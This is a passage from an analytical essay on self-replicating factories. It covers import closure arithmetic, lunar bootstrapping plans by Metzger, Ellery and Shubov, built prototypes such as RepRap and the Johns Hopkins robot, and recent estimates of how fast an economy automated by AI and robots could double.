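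The mass of an import on Smith's list is also a poor guide to its importance. The list includes 3,500 tons of parts for klystrons, the tubes that produce the satellite's microwave beam, but only 21 tons of dopants, the elements that give silicon the right electrical properties. The dopants are 0.02% of the plant's output, but the 110 square kilometres of solar cells it makes each year would not work without them.

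### How imports grow

If *c* is a factory's closure by mass, each ton of imported parts is enough to build 1 ÷ (1 − *c*) tons of factory. At 96% closure that is 25 tons, which is why the engineer George Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, wrote of sending 25 times less material to the Moon.

The saving is large, but imports still grow exponentially. Over *n* doublings they add up to:

imports = (1 − *c*) × seed mass × (2ⁿ − 1)

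For a 100-ton seed, this gives:

| Closure by mass | Factory per imported ton | Imports over 10 doublings | Imports over 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 10,230 tons | 10.5 million tons |
| 95% | 20 tons | 5,115 tons | 5.2 million tons |
| 96% | 25 tons | 4,092 tons | 4.2 million tons |
| 99% | 100 tons | 1,023 tons | 1.0 million tons |
| 99.9% | 1,000 tons | 102 tons | 105,000 tons |

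At 95% closure, ten doublings require imports of 51 times the mass of the seed, half of them for the last doubling. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center put the usual price of reaching low Earth orbit at $10,000 a kilogram. They assumed that landing one kilogram on the Moon requires launching four into orbit. On those figures, launching the seed costs $4 billion and launching the imports costs about $205 billion. The cheaper rockets that SpaceX was then planning would have cut both sums by roughly four-fifths.

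Launch capacity can also end exponential growth. If the owners can land 100 tons of parts a year, a factory with 95% closure can add at most 2,000 tons a year. A 100-ton seed that doubles every year reaches 3,200 tons after five years, but the sixth doubling would need 160 tons of imports. From then on, the factory grows by 2,000 tons a year. If 5% of its equipment wears out annually and the replacements need the same share of imports, it stops growing at 40,000 tons.

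Higher closure postpones this limit but doesn't remove it. Reducing the imported share from 5% to 0.5% lets the factory add ten times as much each year, which allows only 3.3 more doublings before it reaches the limit.

### Heavy machines for light parts

Friedman warned that making a few ounces of chips takes tons of equipment, which is a reason to import them. Freitas and Merkle put the mass of a chip-making machine of several tons at about 35,000 times that of the chips inside it. If each chip weighs one gram, a 3-ton machine would need nearly six years to make its own mass in chips, not the 24 days they estimated.

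Six years need not be a serious bottleneck, because a factory doesn't need its own mass in chips. If chips made up one part in 35,000 of the factory's mass, a 100-ton copy would need only 2.9 kilograms of them. Making one 1-gram chip a minute, the machine would produce that amount in two days and could be idle for the rest of the year.

To make those 3 kilograms of chips itself, the factory would have to copy the whole chip plant. A 3-ton plant weighs as much as the chips for about 1,000 copies of the factory, a number that one seed reaches after ten doublings. Until then, sending the chips takes less launch mass than sending the plant. If a workable plant were a thousand times heavier, this would remain true for about twenty doublings.

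These figures apply to bare chips. The equipment that Metzger and colleagues would send first weighs 7.7 tons, including about 390 kilograms of electronics, or 5% of its mass. At that share, a 100-ton copy needs 5 tons of electronics, well over a thousand times the mass of the chips in the previous example. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that the factory should start making circuit boards and casings long before it makes chips.

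Freitas and Merkle think the equipment problem mostly disappears at molecular scale. They consider a proposed robot arm made of about four million atoms in 50 parts, so it would have only about 50 times the mass of an average part. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would handle its own mass in 4 seconds. Nobody has built the arm, and the calculation leaves out whatever would control it and supply it with atoms.

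Difficulty can also be measured by complexity. In 2003–2004, the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel led a study for NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts on self-replicating machines made of small robotic modules. According to the Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible*, the team concluded that a useful machine of this kind could be less complex than a Pentium 4 processor. Such a machine could still be hard to make, since a processor is the sort of part that other designers would import. The team proposed building microscopic modules next, using standard methods, many from the chip industry, for making tiny mechanical devices. In the study, the team considered trivial self-replication easy but expected a machine that works alone and feeds itself to be extremely difficult.

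### Raising closure one generation at a time

Metzger and colleagues propose starting with equipment that cannot copy itself. Their first shipment includes small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth would operate by remote control. This equipment makes a second generation from poor alloys, so the new machines have to be 2.5 times as heavy as the original design to do the same work. The third generation is 1.5 times as heavy as the original, and from the fourth on the machines are no heavier. The team compares this to landing with modern tools, building the machinery of the 1700s and working back up to the present.

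The second generation needs complete boxes of electronics from Earth. The third makes its own circuit boards, casings and simple components, but not chips. The team aims to make 90% of the electronics on the Moon in the third generation, 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and all of them in the sixth. If electronics stayed at 5% of total mass, reaching the 90% target would cut electronics imports to 0.5% of the mass of new equipment.

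The team modelled two main cases in a spreadsheet, both with a new generation every two years. When the factories work at full speed, the owners land 41 tons in total, and the industry ends up with 40,000 tons of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. When the factories run at half speed on average, the owners land 12 tons, and the industry ends up with 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots. The slower case delays the benefits by about eight years. The team says the whole process takes about 20 years.

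Printing speed matters most. The team assumed that each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15. They found that at the lower speeds, a generation might need ten years to build the next.

Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the printers have to be copied too. If there are so many printers that the other equipment hardly matters, the replication time is the time a printer takes to print its own mass. The team puts this at three months for a 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70% of the time, but those inputs give about six months, or 15 months if the copy is 2.5 times as heavy. The team prefers to print moulds and cast the parts in metal, much as the NASA team had planned in 1980.

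Two other inputs have large effects:

- **Sunlight:** if the machines have power 40% of the time instead of 70%, the final industry is less than a tenth of the size.
- **Assembly:** if the robots work three times more slowly, the mass landed rises to about 83 tons, because more of them have to come from Earth in the early years. Allowing another six to eight years would avoid this.

The closure targets are also inputs, so the spreadsheet calculates how much the owners must launch if lunar industry makes its own chips on schedule, but doesn't test whether it can. Metzger and colleagues expect that after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. But people on Earth assemble those machines from components that many specialist suppliers make, and the Moon would need substitutes for all of them. If the Moon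 never makes chips, imports in the model grow exponentially.

The plan solves the problem of the idle chip plant because one laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon, and other sites could specialise in the same way. Metzger and colleagues avoid the term "self-replicator" because they don't want every site to hold a complete set of machines.

Metzger's team also presents its results as support for the 100-ton seed, since the mass of equipment in the slower case levels off near 100 tons before rising rapidly. The support is weak, as the NASA team had picked 100 tons as a trial value and the plateau appears because Metzger's team chose to halve production.

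*Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter of the NASA report, had already described an initial system that would grow into a larger one able to do everything replication requires. Metzger's team, however, knew of no earlier discussion of starting with a factory that cannot yet replicate itself.

### Designing out the chip

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, wants to redesign the machines so that they need almost no imports. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), he assumes that landing cargo on the Moon costs $2 million per kilogram, so a one-ton seed would cost $2 billion to deliver. That cost falls to $2,000 per kilogram when spread over 1,000 copies, and to $2 when spread over a million. If each machine makes two others per generation, reaching a million copies takes fewer than 13 generations.

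The price falls this far only if the copies need almost nothing from Earth. At 95% closure, each kilogram of factory includes 50 grams of imports, which cost $100,000 to deliver however many copies are made. To keep that cost below $2, imports would have to be less than a millionth of the mass. The orbital launch costs in Metzger's paper come to about $40,000 per kilogram landed, so delivering the same 50 grams would cost $2,000. Some of the disagreement over closure therefore comes from transport prices that differ by a factor of fifty.

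Ellery's method uses as few materials, types of part and manufacturing processes as possible. Iron is the main metal. Electric motors drive the pumps, drills, lathes and printers, and spin flywheels that store energy for the lunar night. The plastics are mostly silicones, which need less of the Moon's scarce carbon.

His most radical change is to replace chips with vacuum tubes. By his account, a chip foundry costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 complex processes, whereas a vacuum tube is mainly a heated filament and metal electrodes in a glass or ceramic shell. Tubes can also be durable, and one in a BBC transmitter ran for more than 26 years. The same technology can turn concentrated sunlight into electricity, so the factory would not need solar cells.

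The drawback of vacuum tubes is their size. Colossus, the British wartime codebreaking computer, had 2,400 of them, roughly the number of transistors on the first commercial microprocessor. Ellery would therefore have the factory print a small electronic neural network for each task instead of using general-purpose computers. The factory would store its programs in magnetic-core memory, which uses a tiny magnetic ring for each bit. He and his colleagues showed that a circuit with two artificial neurons could steer a small robot around obstacles.

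If each magnetic ring stored one bit and weighed a milligram, the LMF's 272-billion-bit description would take 272 tons of rings, nearly three times the mass of the seed. Ellery's factory would need a far shorter description or a lighter kind of memory.

The factory would also need some materials that are scarce in ordinary lunar soil. Ellery proposes getting nickel, cobalt and tungsten from the remains of metallic asteroids that hit the Moon. Sodium and chlorine would come from Earth as salt, and the factory would recycle them. He considers importing salt an advantage, because people could stop the machines from multiplying by withholding it.

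Ellery has since developed both the design and the measure of closure. His 2024 paper, *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines*, uses ratios of physical output to input, which compare how much of a resource the system gets back with how much it puts in. Unlike a closure percentage, these ratios can show whether machines would wear out before they have replaced themselves, the problem that threatened Freitas's interstellar probe.

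*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) is mainly about searching for traces of alien machines, but it includes an updated lunar design. Ellery assumes that a fully grown factory module weighs 20 tons and needs 2 megawatts of electricity, about six times as much power per ton as the LMF. The design reuses nearly all its chemicals, and he expects full closure if the factory can use asteroid material as well as lunar material. He suggests bringing some asteroids to the Moon and landing them softly. Whether the asteroid material counts as an import depends on where one draws the factory's boundary.

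The updated design also requires more materials than the earlier one, and it is harder to keep simple because each improvement needs its own mines and chemical plants. In 2016 Ellery did not plan to extract aluminium. By 2025 he was using it for structures, wiring and mirrors, and he wanted to power the factory with nuclear reactors built from lunar materials. The type of reactor he describes needs graphite, but by his figures carbon makes up only about 100 parts per million of lunar resources. Making a ton of graphite would therefore take at least 10,000 tons of soil, unless the carbon came from asteroids.

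### Importing skilled labour

In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), the mathematician Mikhail Shubov argues that a fully automatic factory is beyond present technology and may remain so for a very long time. He instead proposes a factory that would make simple machines and parts from local materials and import the most complicated equipment from Earth. People on Earth would operate it remotely if it were on the Moon, and astronauts would live beside it if it were farther away.

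Shubov counts a doubling when the colony's mass, power supply and output of machines have all doubled, even if it has not made an exact copy of itself. He gives no seed mass or closure percentage, but he expects the colony to reach several million tons after 10 to 12 doublings. If "several million" means three million, the colony must weigh about 700 to 3,000 tons when exponential growth begins, or 7 to 30 times as much as the LMF seed. Setting up the colony would take about ten years.

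Shubov hopes for a doubling time of less than a year. His main evidence is how quickly industrial machines produce their own mass. A 25-ton machine for making thin steel pipe and a machine for rolling steel plate each take 2 days, while machines that make nuts take 10 to 26 days. A typical part passes through about five machines or robots, so he estimates 12 to 20 days for the whole sequence.

These figures are for working machines, so they are better evidence than most in this literature. They also suggest that conventional tools are faster than 3D printers. From the weights and speeds Shubov lists, one 1,100-kilogram metal printer would take about 7 to 17 weeks to print its own mass in steel, and a 600-kilogram model would take between two and nine years.

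But shaping metal is the fast part of production. In the LMF, 15 to 76 tons of chemical equipment would supply the material for 100 tons of factory a year. At that rate, the equipment would take two to nine months to process its own mass in finished materials. Power, mining and assembly would add more time. Shubov's 12 to 20 days is therefore a minimum for one stage of production and does not establish the doubling time of the whole colony.

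Shubov expects the number of operators to multiply by a little less than two each time the factory doubles. If the factor were 1.9, a crew of 20 would become about 12,000 after ten doublings. At a factory away from the Moon, the operators would need transport, housing and food, and Shubov accepts that shipments from Earth might increase once exponential growth begins. Metzger and colleagues also expect a growing and expensive workforce of remote operators, which is one reason they want robots to become autonomous. Their estimates exclude the cost of that workforce and of developing the technology.

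### Import the last few percent, or redesign?

Redesigning a factory so that it needs fewer imported parts saves launches but usually slows replication. If simpler parts make a factory 2.5 times as heavy for the same output, as in Metzger's second generation, each copy takes 2.5 times as long to make, so ten doublings take 25 years instead of 10. Metzger's team accepts this penalty for a generation or two, until better materials remove it. Ellery also expects simple machines to build more complex ones later, so the two plans differ more in what the factory should import along the way than in what it should eventually become.

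Whether to import parts or make them depends largely on how far the factory has to grow. A 100-ton seed might make everything except the most difficult electronics, which are 0.5% of its mass. Growing to 10,000 tons would then require about 50 tons of imports, which would cost $2 billion to launch at Metzger's price. Delaying the project for years to avoid that expense would make little sense. Growing a millionfold would require half a million tons of imports and cost $20 trillion, and by then the factory would have to make its own electronics.

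A seed can do without a chip plant if its descendants can eventually build one or replace chips with something simpler. Metzger's team sets this as a target but does not design the plant. A two-neuron circuit is also a long way from a controller that could run a factory.

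## How far have real machines got towards copying themselves?

Engineers have built small robots that assemble copies of themselves from a few ready-made modules, and a 3D printer that makes about half of its own parts. Machines that copy themselves unaided from raw material have been proposed but not yet built.

The NASA team's own development programme provides a scale for judging what people have built. *Feasibility* divides it into four phases:

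| Phase | Supplies from outside | What the robot has to make |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finished parts and subassemblies | A copy of itself, which then makes another copy |
| B | More kinds of finished parts | Copies and useful products |
| C | Metal ingots, bars and sheets | Copies, products and the machines that make their parts |
| D | Ores, minerals and soil | All of these, plus the machines that refine the materials |

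The team called the second copy in Phase A the fertility test. Without it, a robot might produce something that looked and moved like itself but couldn't reproduce.

The biggest change comes between Phases B and C. A robot that receives finished parts only has to assemble them. One that receives steel bars needs other machines to cut and shape them. It has to copy those machines too, so they must make their own parts as well as the robot's. Parts closure matters from Phase C on, and Phase D adds materials closure. The team expected Phase C to be much harder than the first two phases, and Phase D to be the hardest.

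### The demonstration that NASA planned

*Realization*, the planning section of the same NASA report, describes the first demonstration, which begins with one working robot and a store of parts for two more. The parts are fairly large, such as circuit cards and single arm joints. Robot 1 assembles a base that holds Robot 2's computer and motor controls, then adds the arms and plugs in the power cord. It copies its own software onto a floppy disk, puts the disk into Robot 2's computer and presses the start button. Robot 2 then builds Robot 3 in the same way, while Robot 1 passes it the parts.

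If each robot built two others, there would be seven after two generations. The robots could then take one another apart by following their instructions in reverse, so the demonstration could be repeated for another audience. The team wanted bolts instead of glue or welds to allow this disassembly. They also wanted no electrical links between the computers, so that onlookers would see separate offspring and not one machine getting bigger.

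The team estimated that the demonstration would take about five years and cost $5–50 million in 1980 dollars. They found no fundamental obstacle, but robots of the time were not designed for other robots to assemble, so engineers would have to redesign both the arms and the computer. In later stages, the robots would start from chips, motors, bearings and gears instead of large parts, and then build machines to make those smaller parts.

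Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro had set out the four phases in more detail in their 20-year programme. The timeline in *Realization* also covers 20 years. Engineers would first demonstrate construction, production, parts-making and materials processing separately, then combine them step by step. Construction would get twice as much time as any of the other three.

If NASA had started in 1981, the programme would have finished in about 2001. But Robert Frosch left the agency when the administration changed that year, and according to Freitas and Merkle, the new leadership chose not to fund the plan. Von Tiesenhausen applied within NASA for money for another study, and the robotics researcher Charles Rosen tried to interest the National Science Foundation, but neither effort led to anything. In June 1983 Frosch wrote to Freitas that he knew of nobody working seriously on the subject.

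Freitas suspected institutional resistance. The engineer George Friedman recalled practical objections from robotics managers, who had told him that self-replication was too difficult, would take too long to research and was unnecessary for the scientific missions they were planning.

Some work continued on paper. Von Tiesenhausen's *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (1982) proposed one control system to run a factory's internal operations, a second to monitor its surroundings and an optional "intelligent" system for especially chaotic environments. A higher level of control would reprogram any factory that had copying errors. He expected the necessary feedback mechanisms to be more complex than any artificial system yet conceived, and he called his outline a very first approach.

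### Robots that assemble robots

People had made simple self-copying devices long before the NASA study. In the 1950s Lionel and Roger Penrose built wooden blocks that hooked together into copies of an existing arrangement when someone shook the surface beneath them. After 1967 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse started work on the SRS72, an automatic assembly machine that he intended as a first step towards a machine that could reproduce itself. According to *More Recent Developments*, Zuse thought the most practical approach was to simplify and standardise the parts and leave the control system outside the machine.

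A robot built at Johns Hopkins University in 2002–2003 passed the fertility test. Jackrit Suthakorn built it with his professor, Gregory Chirikjian, and a high-school student, Andrew Cushing. It had four modules: a controller, a left tread, a right tread and a gripper-and-sensor unit. Freitas and Merkle reprint the 24-step copying procedure. The robot follows painted lines across a 2-by-3-metre surface, picks up each module from a known place and pushes it against the new robot's controller, where magnets and shaped blocks guide it into position. Twenty seconds after completion, the new robot switches itself on and drives to the starting point to build another copy.

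Each copy took 135 seconds. More than 20 trials produced a few slight grasping errors, which Suthakorn attributed to badly placed modules. All the copies could repeat the process.

This is most of Phase A, but it seems to leave out copying the information, because none of the 24 steps copies a program. The controller presumably came with its program already installed, whereas the NASA robot would have had to copy its own software.

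Suthakorn and Chirikjian described student-built systems that copied a control circuit by inspecting it, without von Neumann's separate tape of instructions. In a 2003 course, students had to build a robot arm with a control circuit and a program of 10 to 100 bits, both made of LEGO pieces, some with electronic components inside. The arm was supposed to work as before when connected to the copied circuit and program. The group knew its work fell short of a truly self-replicating robot, which by its own standard would assemble all its subsystems from the most basic components.

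The copying time is a poor guide to how fast such robots could spread. At 135 seconds per doubling, one robot would become a million in 45 minutes, but people would have to make about four million modules and put each one in the right place.

A robot from Cornell University had much the same strengths and weaknesses. It was a stack of four cubes, each split diagonally so that one half could rotate against the other, with electromagnets on the faces. The stack bent to pick up more cubes from two feeding points and, according to Assembly Magazine, copied itself in two and a half minutes. Every cube contained a microcontroller, and power came through the baseplate.

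Other prototypes used simpler parts. Lee and Chirikjian (2007) built a robot that assembled six subsystems into a working copy of itself in a partly structured environment. They argued that many simple parts are a better basis for self-replication than a few complex ones. Matthew Moses had gone further with an earlier machine, made from 16 types of snap-together part, that could move a tool along straight axes. It could build a copy of itself if given enough parts, but its frame was not stiff enough and it needed help to finish.

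Moses's machine illustrates a trade-off between large modules and small parts. Large modules come from the factory stiff, accurate and tested. With small parts, the robot has to achieve the same stiffness and accuracy itself, and also be strong and precise enough to do the assembly.

### A printer that makes half its parts

Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project at the University of Bath. Its 3D printer melts plastic filament and lays it down in thin layers. The printer makes many of its own parts, and a person buys the rest and assembles the copy.

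In *RepRap*, Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) explain that they chose their methods with copying in mind. They rejected any process that needed a laser or an inkjet print head, because the printer was unlikely ever to make one, and they rejected machining because the cutting forces require a massive cast base. Parts that the printer couldn't make had to be cheap and available worldwide.

According to RepRap's own history, the first replication took place on 29 May 2008. A first-generation printer, called Darwin, had made all the printed parts for a second Darwin, which people assembled in New Zealand. Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, found that the printer had made 48% of the parts in a copy, not counting nuts, bolts and other fasteners. The copy then made one of its own parts.

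That is a much weaker fertility test than NASA's, which requires a complete working grandchild. The test also matters more for RepRap than for the robots made of factory-built modules, which are as good in the tenth generation as in the first. A printed part is only as accurate as the printer that made it, so a slightly crooked printer may make parts for a more crooked one.

Sells thought a redesign could raise the share to 67%, and that three new print heads, for resin, a conductive alloy and flexible plastic, could raise it to 94%. The remaining 6% would include motors, cable, a heating element and some of the electronics. The RepRap project later put its share at 70%, but still bought its chips.

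HydraRaptor (2009), the blog of an enthusiast who had built a different kind of printer, lists a set of 109 RepRap parts that weighed 931 grams and took about 100 hours to print, including the throwaway base layers beneath them. Those layers used about 200 grams of plastic and failed prints used another 150, so each kilogram of good parts needed nearly 1.4 kilograms of plastic. For its second model, Mendel, RepRap gives a printed volume of 1,110 cubic centimetres and a building speed of 19 cubic centimetres an hour. At that speed, the parts would take about 58 hours to print.

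The number of printers grew far more slowly than this. Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 RepRap machines after two and a half years. Starting from one machine, that is about twelve doublings, or one every two and a half months. Each doubling therefore took about 18 times as long as printing the HydraRaptor set. The printers probably copied themselves even more slowly than that, because some early machines had moulded or laser-cut parts. Printing speed must have mattered less than the number of people who wanted a machine and the time they needed to find the other parts, assemble it and get it working.

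RepRap doesn't match any one of NASA's phases. It makes useful products, as in Phase B, and it makes parts from feedstock, which is some of the work of Phase C. But it does none of the assembly in Phase A. Jones and colleagues deliberately left assembly to people, observing that machines can make accurate objects tirelessly but do badly at tasks that "would not tax a small child".

Jones and colleagues also questioned whether a machine on Earth should aim for independence. Almost every living species depends on others; clover, for example, needs bees to reproduce. RepRap would similarly reward its human helpers by printing things for them. Jones and colleagues accepted that independence matters for a machine on another world, where there would be no helpers or shops. RepRap is therefore good evidence that partial closure can be useful, but it provides little evidence about whether the LMF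 could have worked.

Other researchers have tried to print complete robots. *More Recent Developments*, which covers work up to about 2019, concludes that this was not yet possible in general without help, because a robot's electronics, actuators and power source all need different materials.

### Discounting ready-made modules

The Johns Hopkins robot copies itself completely and RepRap copies only half of its parts, yet RepRap does more of the manufacturing. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, describes a measure that allows for this, the degree of self-replication:

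degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of a supplied part

If some supplied parts are much more complicated than others, Chirikjian suggests using the most complicated one. Complexity could mean the number of solid pieces in an object, the number of operations or the energy needed to make it, or the length of the computer program that would produce it.

The robot that only has to plug a fuse into its neighbour scores barely more than 1, because one of its "parts" is an almost complete robot. The Cornell machine consists of four identical cubes, so it scores 4 if their complexities add up. The Johns Hopkins robot also has four modules but scores less, because they are unequal. If its controller were ten times as complex as each other module, the total would be 13 and the score 13/10, or 1.3.

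In general, a robot made of *n* parts cannot score more than *n* on this simple count. Chirikjian's rough estimates are higher, perhaps tens or hundreds for the machines built so far and millions for a bacterium, which assembles itself from small molecules. Robots with four or six modules could reach the tens only if the measure also included credit for the assembly. Chirikjian allows for this, since a gearbox does something that a pile of gears cannot. Including that credit changes the scores greatly, so two scores are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

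The measure also gives low scores to machines that need complex vitamin parts. RepRap buys electronics with chips in them, which are probably its most complicated components. If it made 94% of its parts instead of 48% but still bought the same chips, its degree of self-replication would not change. The same would be true of a lunar factory that made everything except its processors. Chirikjian recommends sending computers and lasers from Earth as vitamin parts, partly because this is practical and partly because people could stop the machines by withholding these parts. A low score means that some of the hardest manufacturing happens elsewhere, but the system can still be useful. Parts closure shows how much of the rest the machine does itself.

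Neither figure covers how neatly someone has laid out the parts. Chirikjian measures this with entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible arrangement. If each of four modules is equally likely to be in any of 100 places, there are 100 million arrangements and the entropy is about 27 bits. If each module is always in the same place, the entropy is zero and the robot doesn't need to be able to search. Symmetrical parts make the job easier. A square plate that looks the same after every quarter turn fits in any of four orientations, so the robot needs two fewer bits of information.

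The Johns Hopkins robot worked with parts in known places, so its entropy was close to zero. Von Neumann's imaginary machine had a much harder task because it had to catch and identify parts floating at random. Both machines, though, received their parts ready-made.

### From car factories to robot factories

Factories take in less processed materials than any of these prototypes do. Freitas describes an evolutionary route to self-replication that starts from existing industry. People would identify which factory operations machines can already do, then automate the rest over time.

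Ford's River Rouge complex made nearly every part of a car, starting from Phase D materials on NASA's scale. According to Freitas and Merkle, a 100-mile internal railway moved the materials through the site, which also built tractors and anti-submarine ships.

Ford's River Rouge plant made cars, but a second River Rouge would have needed blast furnaces, rolling mills, presses, locomotives and machine tools. Freitas and Gilbreath mention a common argument against machine reproduction, that an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars could build an assembly line. The argument doesn't rule out all self-replication, because a factory can make things other than cars, but it fairly describes River Rouge's output.

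Robot factories are different because they can use their own products as equipment. In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc planned a robot-making plant with a staff of about 100. The share of its own equipment that such a plant can supply may be small. Suppose robots make up a tenth of the mass of a plant's equipment, and the plant makes half of each robot by mass and buys the motors, bearings and electronics. Its parts closure is then 5%. Other companies would have to supply the other 95% of the equipment for a second plant, including most of the machine tools.

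A plant's closure is separate from the number of people it employs. A plant with no workers could still have low closure if suppliers delivered nearly finished robots for it to bolt together, and one with thousands of workers might make everything itself.

Humanoid robots on humanoid production lines need the same scrutiny, because "robots building robots" could refer to very different jobs. A humanoid that carries boxes of parts to human assemblers is doing warehouse work, which isn't specific to making robots. If it fits an arm to a torso, it does one step of Phase A. To pass the fertility test, humanoids would have to assemble and test a complete humanoid, load its software and leave it able to do the same job, all without human help. They would still be working from finished parts.

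Growth also depends on how much of the labour robots do. If robots do 20% of the labour on a line, the same number of people can produce 25% more robots than they could without that help. If robots do 90%, those people can produce ten times as many. The line still needs more people as it grows unless robots do 100% of the labour. The last few tasks left to people, such as untangling a cable or finding out why a joint won't move, can therefore affect growth more than all the tasks that robots have already taken over.

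The NASA team expected robots to make robots on Earth for ordinary economic reasons. In *Realization* they predicted that robot labour would make robots cheaper, which would open up more uses for them, increase demand and pay for further automation. This doesn't require a robot that can copy itself, because each robot only has to lower the cost of the next one, and people and other factories can do the remaining work.

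## What do these studies add to present forecasts of robot-driven growth?

The NASA team had to start with 100 tons of equipment on bare ground. Present forecasts start with Earth's existing industry and estimate how fast it could grow if AI and robots did the work people do now. Two of the main estimates put the doubling time at about a year. According to a third, which covers robots made in ordinary factories run by people, output of some types of robot could double even faster.

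The early studies can't confirm any of these figures. They are more useful for finding out what a figure leaves out.

### How long does capital take to produce its own value?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar published the simplest estimate in 2025 for the research organisation Forethought. They assume that AI does all cognitive work cheaply and controls robots as well as people control their own bodies, while machines and materials stay as they are today. They estimate the doubling time in two ways.

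The first approach is to calculate how long physical capital (factories, machines and infrastructure) takes to produce its own value. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value a year takes one year. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so their capital took about two years. (Davidson and Hadshar print billions instead of trillions, but the ratio is the same.) The NASA team calculated replication time in the same way, using kilograms instead of dollars.

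Davidson and Hadshar shorten the two years to roughly one or less. Labour makes up about half the cost of producing capital. Robots would also cost money, but they could keep factories running day and night. Better management by AI might also raise productivity two- to fourfold. Unlike the two years, which come from economic data, the halving is a judgement about AI that nobody has yet deployed. The method also counts a dollar of biscuits the same as a dollar of machine tools, although a biscuit factory can't help to build another factory.

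Their second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But rapid growth would require new robot factories, and building those in a few weeks would be extremely expensive. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one to two years, and cheaper cognitive labour lowers it to about one year.

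Davidson and Hadshar give the second method less weight, which seems right. The wage someone will pay for a robot's work is weak evidence of how many robot parts the robot could make, and wages would fall if robots became plentiful.

### Copying a whole economy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder draws on the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double its physical output roughly every year.

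The mathematics is in a longer series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). If people consume nothing and the economy doesn't trade, each industry's output has three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry, and g is the growth rate. A is the materials and services used up per dollar of output, D is the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K is the stock of equipment and buildings required per dollar of yearly output. Von Neumann, who imagined the machine in a sea of parts, also showed how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

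The simplest case is a single industry that makes everything. Suppose that for each dollar of output it used 40 cents of its own goods, spent 10 cents on replacements and needed a dollar's worth of equipment. Half its output would be left for expansion, so its growth rate g would be 0.5 a year and it would double in 1.4 years. With hundreds of industries, the calculation also finds the mix that grows fastest.

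The table converts the growth rates in the series into doubling times in months. Each row adds an assumption to those above it.

| Assumption | Current working hours | Round the clock, with maintenance | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy cost more | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New equipment and buildings take time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
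| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Consumption makes the largest difference. Binder gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output and argues that competition between companies and countries would push reinvestment higher.

The cost of robots matters more than the article suggests. Binder writes there that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. But in the series, raising the cost of robots and computing tenfold lengthens the doubling time at current working hours from 1.2 years to 2.1.

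The doubling time also depends on the energy source. With factories running round the clock, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and four hours of battery storage would lengthen it from about 11 months to 18, at the costs projected for 2030. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed, so the true delay would be longer.

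With free labour, the same method gives an average of 1.3 years for 16 rich countries, from one year in France to 1.8 in Germany, so the result is not specific to American industry. But the method assumes that a country could make everything it now imports, since the model has no foreign trade.

Binder thinks factories designed for robots could double in four to eight months. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he removes offices and other things only human workers need, and replaces durable machines with cheaper ones that wear out sooner. He also brings back older production methods that used more labour and less equipment, because labour would be cheap again.

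At such speeds, construction time becomes a serious obstacle. If equipment produces its own value *k* times a year and new equipment takes τ years to enter service, the growth rate satisfies:

g = k × e^(−gτ)

With no delay, raising *k* from 1 to 2 halves the doubling time, from 8.3 months to 4.2. With a six-month delay, the doubling time falls only from 11.8 months to 7.3. Faster machines therefore help less and less unless people or robots also build factories faster.

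Shrinking the machines is one way to speed them up. In a comment on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, its author calculates that a machine shop at a fifth of normal scale could double in about five weeks, compared with about a year for a full-sized, human-staffed shop. The author accepts that ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way, and nobody has built the shop.

All these rates apply to an economy that has already changed its mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output today and would make up 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The lunar seed would have consisted entirely of equipment for making more equipment, but an existing economy has to build up its machinery industry first. In Binder's model of this changeover, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, so the headline figure of one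 year doesn't apply to the first few years after AGI.

### How many robots could people build?

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière (2026) consider a narrower case in which robots suddenly become useful for most manual work, buyers have almost unlimited money, and human engineers and workers still run the factories. They mostly set aside robots building robots, because they expect that to matter only once many capable robots are already at work.

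They begin with present trends:

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
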